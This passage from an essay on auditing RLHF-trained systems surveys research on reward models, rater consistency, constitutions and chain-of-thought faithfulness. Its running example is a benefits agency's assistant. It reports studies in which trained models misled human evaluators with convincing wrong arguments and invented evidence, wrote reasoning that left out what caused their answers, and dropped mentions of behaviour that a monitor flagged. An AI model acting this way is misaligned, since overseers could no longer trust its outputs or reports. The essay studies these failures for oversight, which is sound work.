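The 34-point drop for sustainability probably came from raters rejecting off-topic answers. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Three-quarters of the raters also placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, which makes hostility to environmental concerns a less likely explanation. A regulator who read only the table would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the raters. She might still have been right to worry about the reward model, which could learn to penalise sustainability even when somebody asks about it.

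Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure any feature caused the raters' choices, and that a short description written by a language model rarely captures a feature completely. They recommend treating the descriptions as a starting point and going back to the data.

A more important limit for the benefits assistant is that the researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, because raters may choose mainly on correctness there and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. A refusal letter involves both taste and fact. The method might detect that raters preferred a sympathetic tone, but it could easily miss that they preferred letters with the income calculated correctly, which is the preference the claimant would most want to know about.

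### Starting from named reasons

Wojtowicz and colleagues start instead from reasons that a language model suggests. They pre-registered their experiments on dilemmas and films, publicly fixing their hypotheses before collecting data. They had 450 people judge dilemmas and 449 choose between films.

About a third of the participants in each experiment made choices without seeing or correcting the model's inferences, so their data can be used to test the named dimensions by themselves. A preference model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than one restricted to ten random directions in the embedding, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. It also did at least as well as a model restricted to the ten directions that capture the most variation among the options, so using dimensions that people can read did not reduce accuracy in these two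 domains.

Responses from language models are a harder case. As mentioned earlier, 15 named dimensions, such as conciseness and clarity, covered only 6 per cent. The paper's figures imply that the best possible 15 directions would have covered about 43 per cent, so the responses did differ in regular ways, most of which the named dimensions missed.

Named dimensions may capture what people care about even when their coverage is low. The dimensions for moral dilemmas covered only 15 per cent of the variation and still predicted choices well, presumably because people ignore most of the ways in which two options differ. Without an experiment on language-model responses, we don't know whether the same holds for the material that RLHF raters see. An auditor who receives a summary in terms of clarity and conciseness should ask how well it predicts labels that were not used to produce it.

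### Reward models built to be read

An auditor using these methods reconstructs the raters' standards from outside. A developer could make this easier by building a reward model that breaks down each score.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, route every score through ten named concepts, among them correctness, safety, verbosity and readability. One network scores the response on each concept, and another reads the prompt and sets how much each concept counts. The reward is the weighted sum:

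r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Suppose an auditor compares two refusal letters on two of the concepts, correctness and readability. The first letter scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for readability, and the second scores 0.6 and 0.8. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 and readability 0.2, the first letter wins by 0.76 to 0.64. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the second wins by 0.72 to 0.48. From the second set of weights, the auditor could see that the developer's reward model was trading correctness for readability on this claim, but not why, because the network that sets the weights is as opaque as any other.

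The concept names may also be misleading. In the experiments, the language model GPT-4o supplied the concept labels instead of people, so "correctness" means what GPT-4o judged to be correct. Collecting labels from people for every concept and every pair would be expensive, and Laguna and colleagues focus mainly on choosing which ones to collect. Choosing the labels expected to be most informative improved the reward model's accuracy on the concepts faster than choosing at random, while its accuracy on the overall preferences stayed about the same.

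Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, use features that the network learns itself. They keep only the first half of a language model's layers and pass the internal activity at the end of the response through a sparse autoencoder. The score is again a weighted sum, this time of the active features, with the same weights for every prompt. GPT-4o then describes the features from examples of text that activate them.

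A reward model can provide a readable breakdown without losing accuracy, though people often assume otherwise. The largest version of this reward model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than any other model in the comparison, including GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and a conventional reward model nearly twice its size at 71.8. Two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2, so the result depends on the model's size.

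It is less clear whether anyone could read the breakdown. With the reported settings, the largest version has 65,536 features, and up to 192 of them can contribute to a single score. The feature descriptions are also imprecise. GPT-4o associated one positively weighted feature with communication, privacy and ethics, and the paper lists it under "ethical considerations". The text that activates it includes a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also a stock line inviting the user to send further questions. An auditor who relied on the heading might conclude that the developer was rewarding ethical care, when some of the reward was for a polite sign-off.

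An auditor would do better to experiment with the weights. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety-related feature by a constant, and the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose while the other scores barely changed. The auditor could likewise set a suspicious weight to zero and see which letters drop in the ranking. This would show her how the feature affects the scores, even if its description is poor. The layers that compute the features from the letter would still be just as hard to follow.

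### Getting hold of the reward model

An auditor needs the reward model to do any of this, and developers have tended to keep theirs private. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that reward models need more scrutiny because developers use them to turn people's judgements into a training signal. Outsiders were examining finished language models closely, but few developers had released a reward model or evaluated one rigorously. A researcher can experiment with a closed chatbot and find a failure that the company never mentioned, but she cannot test a private reward model this way, even though the developer may use it to train its next system.

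Lambert and colleagues call for more transparency about reward models and suggest several tests. An evaluator could check whether a score stays the same when the wording of a text changes but its meaning doesn't, compare the scores of potentially harmful texts with those of neutral ones, or search for strings that get unexpectedly high scores. These tests need only black-box access to the reward model, so a developer could allow them without sharing the weights.

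For the refusal letters, the auditor could change the claimant's name, pad a letter with empty sentences, or replace a real regulation with an invented one, and see how the score changes. She could also write a short, well-sourced letter and a long, unsourced one, a pair the raters never compared, and query the reward model on each to see which it scores higher. She could not learn this from the labels. The best argument for access to the reward model as well as the labels is that the model is a function anyone can test on new cases, whereas the labels cover only the cases raters saw.

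Open reward models have become much more common since 2023. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues alone includes eight. But the claimant's expert cannot learn anything about the reward model used to train the agency's assistant by studying an open research model.

Even the right reward model is an imperfect record of what the raters wanted. The language model it is built on may introduce biases from pretraining that no rater expressed. Lambert and colleagues also cite studies in which people and reward models agreed on only about 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons. An auditor should therefore treat the reward model as evidence of what the developer optimised for, and the labels and instructions as evidence of what the raters and the developer intended.

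### Whether raters share a standard

Agreement of 60 or 75 per cent sounds respectable until one remembers that two people tossing coins over the same pairs would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two raters agree on 70 per cent of the letter pairs, and each picks the first letter half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The raters have got 40 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

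The same 70 per cent agreement can mean much less if the raters instead mark single letters as acceptable or unacceptable. If each rater accepts 80 per cent of the letters, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa then falls to about 0.06, and the raters hardly share a standard. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the raters used each label as well as how often they agreed.

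Disagreement between raters also limits how well any summary of the labels can predict them. If one letter in each pair really is better and each rater independently picks it with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 70 per cent then implies that q is about 0.82, so even an auditor who knew the raters' shared standard perfectly would mispredict nearly one label in five.

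Kappa does not show why raters disagree. Some may be careless, and others may be applying different standards with equal care. In Community Alignment, raters as a whole strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs. Movva and colleagues could tell which labels came from the same rater, and they estimate that 18 per cent of raters leaned towards paragraphs. A reward model that gives one score for everybody hides that minority. High agreement doesn't prove that a standard is good, since two raters who always pick the longer letter would have a kappa of 1.

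In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examine whether individual raters are consistent. They found 683 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated two near-identical exchanges on a scale from 0 to 100. In a fifth of them, the two ratings were at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36 per cent of the paired ratings were at least that far apart, although the requests being compared were less alike. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for much the same help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

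Survey researchers have known for decades that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the content was identical, and classified 57 per cent as reflecting no real preference and 32 per cent as reflecting a preference formed on the spot. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the percentages don't show that most ratings lack a real preference.

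Such errors did not cancel out over thousands of labels in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

These numbers may not apply directly to preference labels, because the data are ratings, and a person whose rating of an answer drifts from 87 to 54 might still choose the same answer from a pair both times. The PluriHarms comparisons of similar prompts also rest on only seven pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Raters of the refusal letters would presumably be consistent about a letter that cites the wrong regulation, but less consistent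 about whether a letter is compassionate enough.

On the second kind of question, an auditor's summary of the labels could be accurate without describing a standard that any rater holds. A developer can check for this fairly cheaply by giving raters some of the same pairs again, weeks later and in the opposite order. If the choices often change, the auditor should not describe the pattern in the labels as the raters' considered view.

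### Writing the principles down

Bai and colleagues proposed to avoid the problem of unreadable labels by stating the objective in words, as a list of about ten principles they called a constitution. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer against one principle, rewrote it, and repeated the process with other principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the final versions. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these labels with human labels for helpfulness and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

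Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, and a developer can also publish a model specification, a document that sets out how its model should behave. Either document is easier for a regulator to inspect than 20,000 labels. She can read it in an afternoon, compare it with the law, object to a principle, or notice that one is missing. If the benefits assistant's constitution included a preference for letters that discourage appeals, she would see it immediately, but she might miss the same preference in the labels. She can also hold the developer to a written principle by looking for decisions that breach it, whereas it is hard to say what breaching a set of labels would mean.

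But the principles affect the assistant only through the model that applies them. If a principle says to choose the less harmful answer, the labelling model determines what counts as harmful. Like human raters, it produces many labels, which the reward model condenses just as opaquely. An auditor with access to the AI-generated labels could summarise them with the method of Movva and colleagues and compare the result with the constitution. In the 2022 experiments, the constitution covered only harmlessness, so what counted as helpful still depended on human labels, with the difficulties described above.

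*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares written principles with legal rules, and training examples with precedents. Judges work out what a rule means by applying it to successive cases, and past cases often support more than one reading. This analogy is not evidence about any particular model, but it helps explain why neither the principles nor the examples are enough on their own. A regulator who has only the constitution is like a lawyer who has the statute but no case law. A regulator who has only the preference labels is worse off than a lawyer who has only precedents, because judges give reasons for their decisions and the labels contain none.

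How closely a model follows its constitution has to be tested by experiment. Bai and colleagues tested how well language models could do the labelling, using 438 comparisons they had written, each with a better and a worse answer. The largest models, when they reasoned in writing first, came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Crowdworkers also compared the finished assistants and, at a given level of helpfulness, judged those trained with the constitution to be less harmful than those trained on human labels for harm. So the principles did move behaviour in the intended direction. But because the workers judged harmlessness as a whole, we can't tell from their judgments how often the model followed any one principle.

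An auditor can measure how often an AI system follows a principle if the principle is specific enough. Suppose a benefits assistant's constitution requires every refusal for lack of evidence to name the missing document. The auditor could submit 1,000 claims, each with one document removed, and count how many of the refusals name it. If 97 per cent do, she has good evidence that the assistant follows the principle on such claims. She would still not know whether it refused because the document was missing.

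## Experiments on whether answers and written reasoning become easier to check

Training on human feedback might make a system easier to inspect without exposing its decision process. Raters who like clear letters could teach the benefits assistant to write refusals that anyone can check against the file and the regulations, and to set out its reasoning in steps that a caseworker can follow. Researchers can test this by asking people to check outputs that a model produced before and after training, and counting the checkers' mistakes.

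### Human checkers before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage and argue for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) long. In the second, the model had to write programs that solved difficult problems from a dataset called APPS. Both starting models were small, with about seven billion weights, and the researchers had already fine-tuned them to imitate good examples.

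For QuALITY, the researchers trained one version against a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). For APPS, they had too few human judgements of programs to build a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked programs mainly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. This substitute agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

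Human evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions from each dataset. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts. For QuALITY, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could read the passage. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

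| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time after training, whereas tossing a coin between the two answers would have been wrong half the time. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so it compares errors on the same questions. If a caseworker's checking worsened as much as the evaluators' did in the first row, she would let through 26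 out of 40 wrong letters instead of 16.

Between 71 and 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. With only ten students, though, the rise in individual error rates on APPS was barely significant (p = 0.049).

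Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based directly on whether their outputs were correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The problem of misleading answers therefore came from what the training rewarded, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators' comments and the models' outputs suggest how the evaluators were misled. Before training, the QuALITY model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which made its errors easy to catch. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. After training, the APPS model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (named sections of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on tests,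 which the programs often passed. One incorrect program passed every test that evaluators wrote, but only 27 per cent of the tests in APPS.

Wen and colleagues also looked for signs of these errors inside the model, using a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993. Wen and colleagues modified the method and tried many settings, but on their own trained model even the best result was little better than chance. This may be because a small model has no internal signal that separates its correct programs from its incorrect ones. Still, a probe that catches planted flaws may not catch flaws that arise by accident.

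### The problems in the training code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on these experiments. They reran the QuALITY training with the general reward model and again found that the reward model's scores rose while the share of correct answers fell slightly. But their trained models picked the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published starting model answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases. A model that was using the passages would not do this, so they checked the code.

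The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can favour arguments that sound right, but it cannot check whether they are right.

The model in training also received very little of the passage, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that they did not in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The model therefore usually had to guess, and it could earn a higher reward only by arguing better for its guess.

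A milder version of this problem occurred on APPS. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would explain some of the loss of readability without involving human approval.

The researchers corrected and reran one of the three setups, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave both the language model and the reward model the whole passage. This required a language model that can handle longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The share of correct answers rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training (an appendix gives 36 to 70), whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to 50.

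To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but removed the previously missing text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but the original pattern, in which the score rises while correctness falls, did not return. This suggests that the missing text did not cause the pattern by itself, although the researchers write that it was entirely responsible.

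The rerun also had no human evaluators. The corrected model still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether people would find those errors easier or harder to spot than the starting model's.

Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately limited the reward models' information, because people with little time can't check a long source for every answer either. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still call the misleading behaviour unintended, since they never asked for deception or explicitly rewarded it, but they accept that others may define "unintended" differently.

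The reply is partly convincing, because raters in real projects sometimes judge answers they can't verify. But the 2024 paper describes its training as a standard pipeline and, as Chandna and colleagues point out, doesn't mention the missing passages. It's also hard to see why a developer would knowingly train a model to answer questions about texts it hasn't been given.

The critics consider it clear in theory that training for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that these experiments show how often it happens when developers train on labels from paid raters.

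Despite the criticism, the human measurements still show that people with limited time became worse at judging these outputs. The criticism weakens the programming result less than the QuALITY results, because most of the programming problem descriptions were complete. However, the programming experiment only simulates RLHF, because its reward came from two automatic tests. Together, the experiments support the claim that if whoever scores the outputs cannot check them, training can raise approval without raising correctness and can make errors harder to find.

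A benefits agency could easily create that situation by asking raters to compare refusal letters without showing them the claim files. So an auditor should ask what the raters saw and what inputs the reward model received. In the QuALITY experiment, describing the reward model as "trained on human preferences" would have been accurate, but an auditor would have needed the code to find out that the reward model never received the passage.

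### Training a model to be checkable

A developer can also directly reward a model for answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. Legibility here means how well a reader can follow a solution and spot any errors in it. They measured it by how accurately human contractors could judge, within 45 seconds, whether a solution was correct.

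The researchers first trained a comparison model only to get the right answer, using an automatic check that ignored whether anyone could follow the solution. The model's accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and later in training its text became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging those from less heavily trained models. The contractors did worst on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

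The alternative is a game between two language models, in which a large prover writes solutions and a much smaller verifier judges whether they are correct. In the main experiments the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. The game aims at two properties:

- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

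Without soundness, a prover could learn a style that the verifier always accepts, whether or not the answer is right. To guard against this, the researchers instruct the same prover to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it earns rewards for solutions that convince the verifier, but those solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

The version that worked best compares each solution's verifier score with the average for other solutions to the same problem. A below-average solution gets −1 whatever the role. An above-average solution gets its lead over the average as a reward if it suits the role, and the same amount as a penalty if it doesn't. Here is an example with four solutions to one problem:

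| Solution | Verifier's score, relative to the average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The second solution is correct but gets a penalty even in the helpful role, because the verifier rated it less convincing than the others. This penalty pushes the model towards writing that a weaker reader can check.

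After each round, the researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next. Over several rounds, the sneaky prover generally needed more training to find a trick that worked. Its errors also became subtler, from early ones that included obvious blunders to later ones that might be a single wrong step in translating the problem into an equation.

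By the end, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those of the starting model, and the prover solved substantially more problems. So people benefited even though the training had only made the solutions easier for a small language model to check. However, the method improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a loss researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60 per cent with the method and 80 per cent with training for correct answers alone.

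In a variation closer to ordinary RLHF, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, much as RLHF rewards a high score from the reward model. They stopped each round when the prover's accuracy on the training problems had fallen below 20 per cent, then retrained the verifier on the results before starting the next. The verifier became harder to fool in some respects, but contractors were no better at judging the solutions in later rounds. The researchers warn that this comparison, like their human test of the sneaky solutions, comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The result is consistent with the others but is weak evidence by itself.

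The verifier's size also matters. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but less legible. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If the result holds, a developer who wants letters that claimants can check should probably not use the most capable model available as the verifier.

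These experiments suggest that training can make an AI system's writing easier to check, but they are weaker evidence that human feedback does this. People tested how easy the text was to check, but the training signal came from known answers and a small language model. OpenAI presents the reduced reliance on human judgement as an advantage. The text improved because the reward depended on a weaker checker being able to catch errors. Human raters might provide such a reward if a developer asked them to find errors it had planted in the letters, but that is a different task from choosing the better of two letters.

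The method would also be hard to apply elsewhere. It needs training problems with known answers, and the experiments covered one dataset of fairly easy mathematics problems. An agency could perhaps use claims that tribunals have already decided, but many judgements about illness or hardship have no agreed answer.

### A right answer with a separate explanation

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explaining how the model reasoned. A reader can verify a legible solution without knowing how the model reached it. They argue that in high-stakes settings correctness matters more than understanding. That is reasonable for arithmetic but less convincing for benefits decisions, because a refusal that is right under the income rules may still be unlawful discrimination if the claimant's nationality led the agency's system to apply those rules more strictly to her.

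In newer work, Kim and Lee split the task between two models to avoid the legibility tax. They train the first, the solver, only to get the right answer. The second, the translator, rewrites the solver's working in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. They train the translator in a game like the one above, with a penalty if it convinces the verifier of a wrong answer from the solver.

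In the researchers' tests on 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver got 57.0 per cent right, and 56.9 per cent of the translated solutions were correct. Their version of the original game reached 22.3 per cent, but they note that the model in that game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of the gap. They didn't test the translations on people, so their claim that the translations are more legible rests on their own reading of samples, which became shorter and more structured.

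Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which it did 99.8 per cent of the time. This is a much weaker requirement than giving the claimant the actual reason for the decision. Suppose the solver refuses her claim because the file is short, and the translator writes a tidy letter that attributes the refusal to her income. The letter counts as faithful because it keeps the answer, and a lawyer can check it line by line, but it comes from a model that had no part in the decision. An agency could use this design to give claimants better letters without losing accuracy, but an inspector would also need the solver's original working.

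### Approving the reasoning step by step

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each piece of text a model generates depends on the text before it, so this reasoning can influence the answer. In the original QuALITY experiment, the model gave its answer first, so the argument that evaluators read could not have influenced the answer.

Applying human feedback to written reasoning therefore looks like a promising way to improve inspectability. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue for rewarding each step instead of only the final answer. People marked individual steps in a model's solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict these labels, of which they collected about 800,000.

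A label on a single step gives a developer much more information than a label on a whole solution. If a rater marks the third step as incorrect, where the benefits assistant counted a child's savings as the claimant's income, the developer can see what went wrong. Lightman and colleagues argue that rewarding steps is also more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, because it encourages the model to follow a process that people have approved.

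Their experiment supports the first advantage. They had a model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to choose the best. A reward model trained on steps chose a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for one trained on final answers. But they didn't test the claim about interpretability. They didn't use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, or measure whether people could check the chosen solutions more easily. Kirchner and colleagues add that supervising each step is expensive.

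The argument also has a gap, because raters approve only the written steps. Approving those steps comes close to approving the model's process only if its answer depends on them.

### Whether the reasoning reports what produced the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a professor favours that answer or a piece of data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned using it.

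Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so an auditor can't tell whether reasoning is complete from how thorough it looks.

The researchers also tested whether further reinforcement learning on correct answers would increase faithfulness. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder set.

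Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, separately, whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. By their count, this kind of unfaithfulness affected 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

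The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet conflict less than they seem to, because they are shares of different groups. The first is a share of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and the second is a share of all question pairs, most of which probably gave the model no reason to contradict itself. A model may rarely go wrong in this way but still usually fail to mention the cause when it does. The refused claimant cares about these rarer cases because she suspects that something improper affected the decision on her claim.

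The hint experiments may also make written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out at least some of the steps it uses. If the assistant adds up 14 months of irregular earnings, the sums in its reasoning probably contribute to the total. An influence such as nationality needs no written working, so it could easily be missing from the text.

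Neither study compared a model before and after training on human feedback, so they don't show whether such feedback makes reasoning more or less faithful. Both used models from 2025 or earlier, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. An auditor can still reuse their method. If she resubmits a claim with a different nationality and the decision changes, but the reasoning doesn't mention nationality either time, she knows it left out something that affected the decision. This requires only black-box access, as long as the agency lets her see the reasoning.

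### Why rewarding good-looking reasoning can spoil the record

Suppose the assistant refuses claims because their files are short, and sends the same letter whatever reason it writes down. Before training, its written reasoning is candid 60 per cent of the time, stating that the file is short and the claim should probably fail. The rest of the time, the reasoning cites the income limit, which is a more respectable ground for refusal.

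Now the developer shows raters the reasoning as well as the letter. Raters dislike the candid version, and the reward model scores the respectable one a point higher. With the drift penalty τ at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the candid version's share falls from 60 to 17 per cent. The assistant refuses the same claims as before, but an auditor who reads its reasoning is now much less likely to find out why.

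The developer would have hoped that the assistant would stop relying on the length of the file. Training might achieve that in some cases, but the assistant can earn the full point just by changing its wording. Researchers have also found that when training penalises reasoning that a monitoring system flags, a model may continue the behaviour and stop mentioning it.

If the graders see only the letter, both versions score the same and the candid version keeps its 60 per cent share. This is the reason for keeping written reasoning away from graders, human or model, a practice OpenAI reports in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the pressure on it entirely, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the letter. Training the assistant to write respectable letters may also make its reasoning more respectable.

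Leaving a model's written reasoning alone as evidence conflicts with step-by-step approval, which needs someone to read and reward that reasoning. It is difficult to do both with the same text. Kirchner and colleagues see this problem in their own method, which trained the reasoning itself to be legible. They suggest leaving the reasoning as it is and training a second model to turn it into a clear justification. They warn that any training pressure on the reasoning could make the model less accurate and more likely to hide its intentions.

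For the benefits assistant, this would mean keeping both the letter and the written reasoning for every claim. Raters could reward the letter for clarity, while the agency would store the unrewarded reasoning for inspectors. If the letter cites the claimant's income and the reasoning mentions only a thin file, the auditor has a discrepancy to investigate. If the two match, she would still have to change the income figure and check whether the assistant still refuses the claim, because even unrewarded reasoning can leave out the cause.

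## Studies of what feedback training changes inside a model

Written reasoning can leave out the cause of a refusal, so an auditor may want to study the computation itself. If the developer of the benefits assistant gives her white-box access to copies of the model saved just before and just after training on human feedback, she can run both on the same claim and compare their computations. Researchers have done this with open models for several years. They have learned a fair amount about what such training changes, but much less about whether it makes a model easier to explain.

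### Comparing two copies of a model

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, and the layer's components use that list and add to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Neurons respond to particular patterns in the list, and each active neuron adds its own set of numbers. These numbers are the model's internal activity, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends.

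The auditor could train a probe to predict the claimant's nationality from this activity. If the probe is more accurate on the later copy, training has made nationality easier to read from the activity, though the model may still not use it.

Movva and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to differences between responses, but the same tool can also break a model's internal activity down into features. To compare two copies of a model, researchers often use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both copies and shows which features they share.

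Neither tool shows what caused an answer. To find out, the auditor has to change the model's internal activity. In activation patching, she runs the model on one claim but replaces a component's activity with values from another run. If replacing a single attention head's activity turns the refusal into a grant, that head contributed to the refusal.

She can also compare the probabilities that the two copies give to each possible next token, without using their internal activity. This needs more than ordinary black-box access, because a chatbot normally returns only the text.

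### Whether internal activity matches the feedback

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe could recover the feedback from a trained model's activity. They used four small models, the largest with about two billion weights. They rewarded three of them for writing positive text about films, scoring the text with a dictionary in which people had rated words from −4 to +4. They also trained all four with DPO, once on the human preferences in HH-RLHF and once on a dataset that prefers toxic answers.

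The researchers took activity from the five layers whose weights had changed most, passed it through sparse autoencoders and trained probes on the result. After the DPO training, the probes distinguished rewarded from penalised text at least 99.8 per cent of the time. They were much worse at predicting the ratings of individual words. The rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only the highest value was statistically significant. The probes usually predicted the correct sign, but one gave −0.81 for "precious", which people had rated 2.7.

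The near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because Llama 3 had graded the texts and the researchers used its grades to build clearly contrasting versions. Their baseline for the word ratings was a regression with random weights. A probe on each model before feedback training would have been a more useful comparison, because a pretrained model may already distinguish praise from abuse.

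Marks and colleagues also switched off the features that GPT-4 had linked to the film task. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So these features accounted for little of what the models had learned. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't explain how the features work together. An auditor could use such a probe to confirm that a refusal letter resembles the letters raters liked, but she could learn that more easily from the reward model.

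### Whether training removes an unwanted capacity
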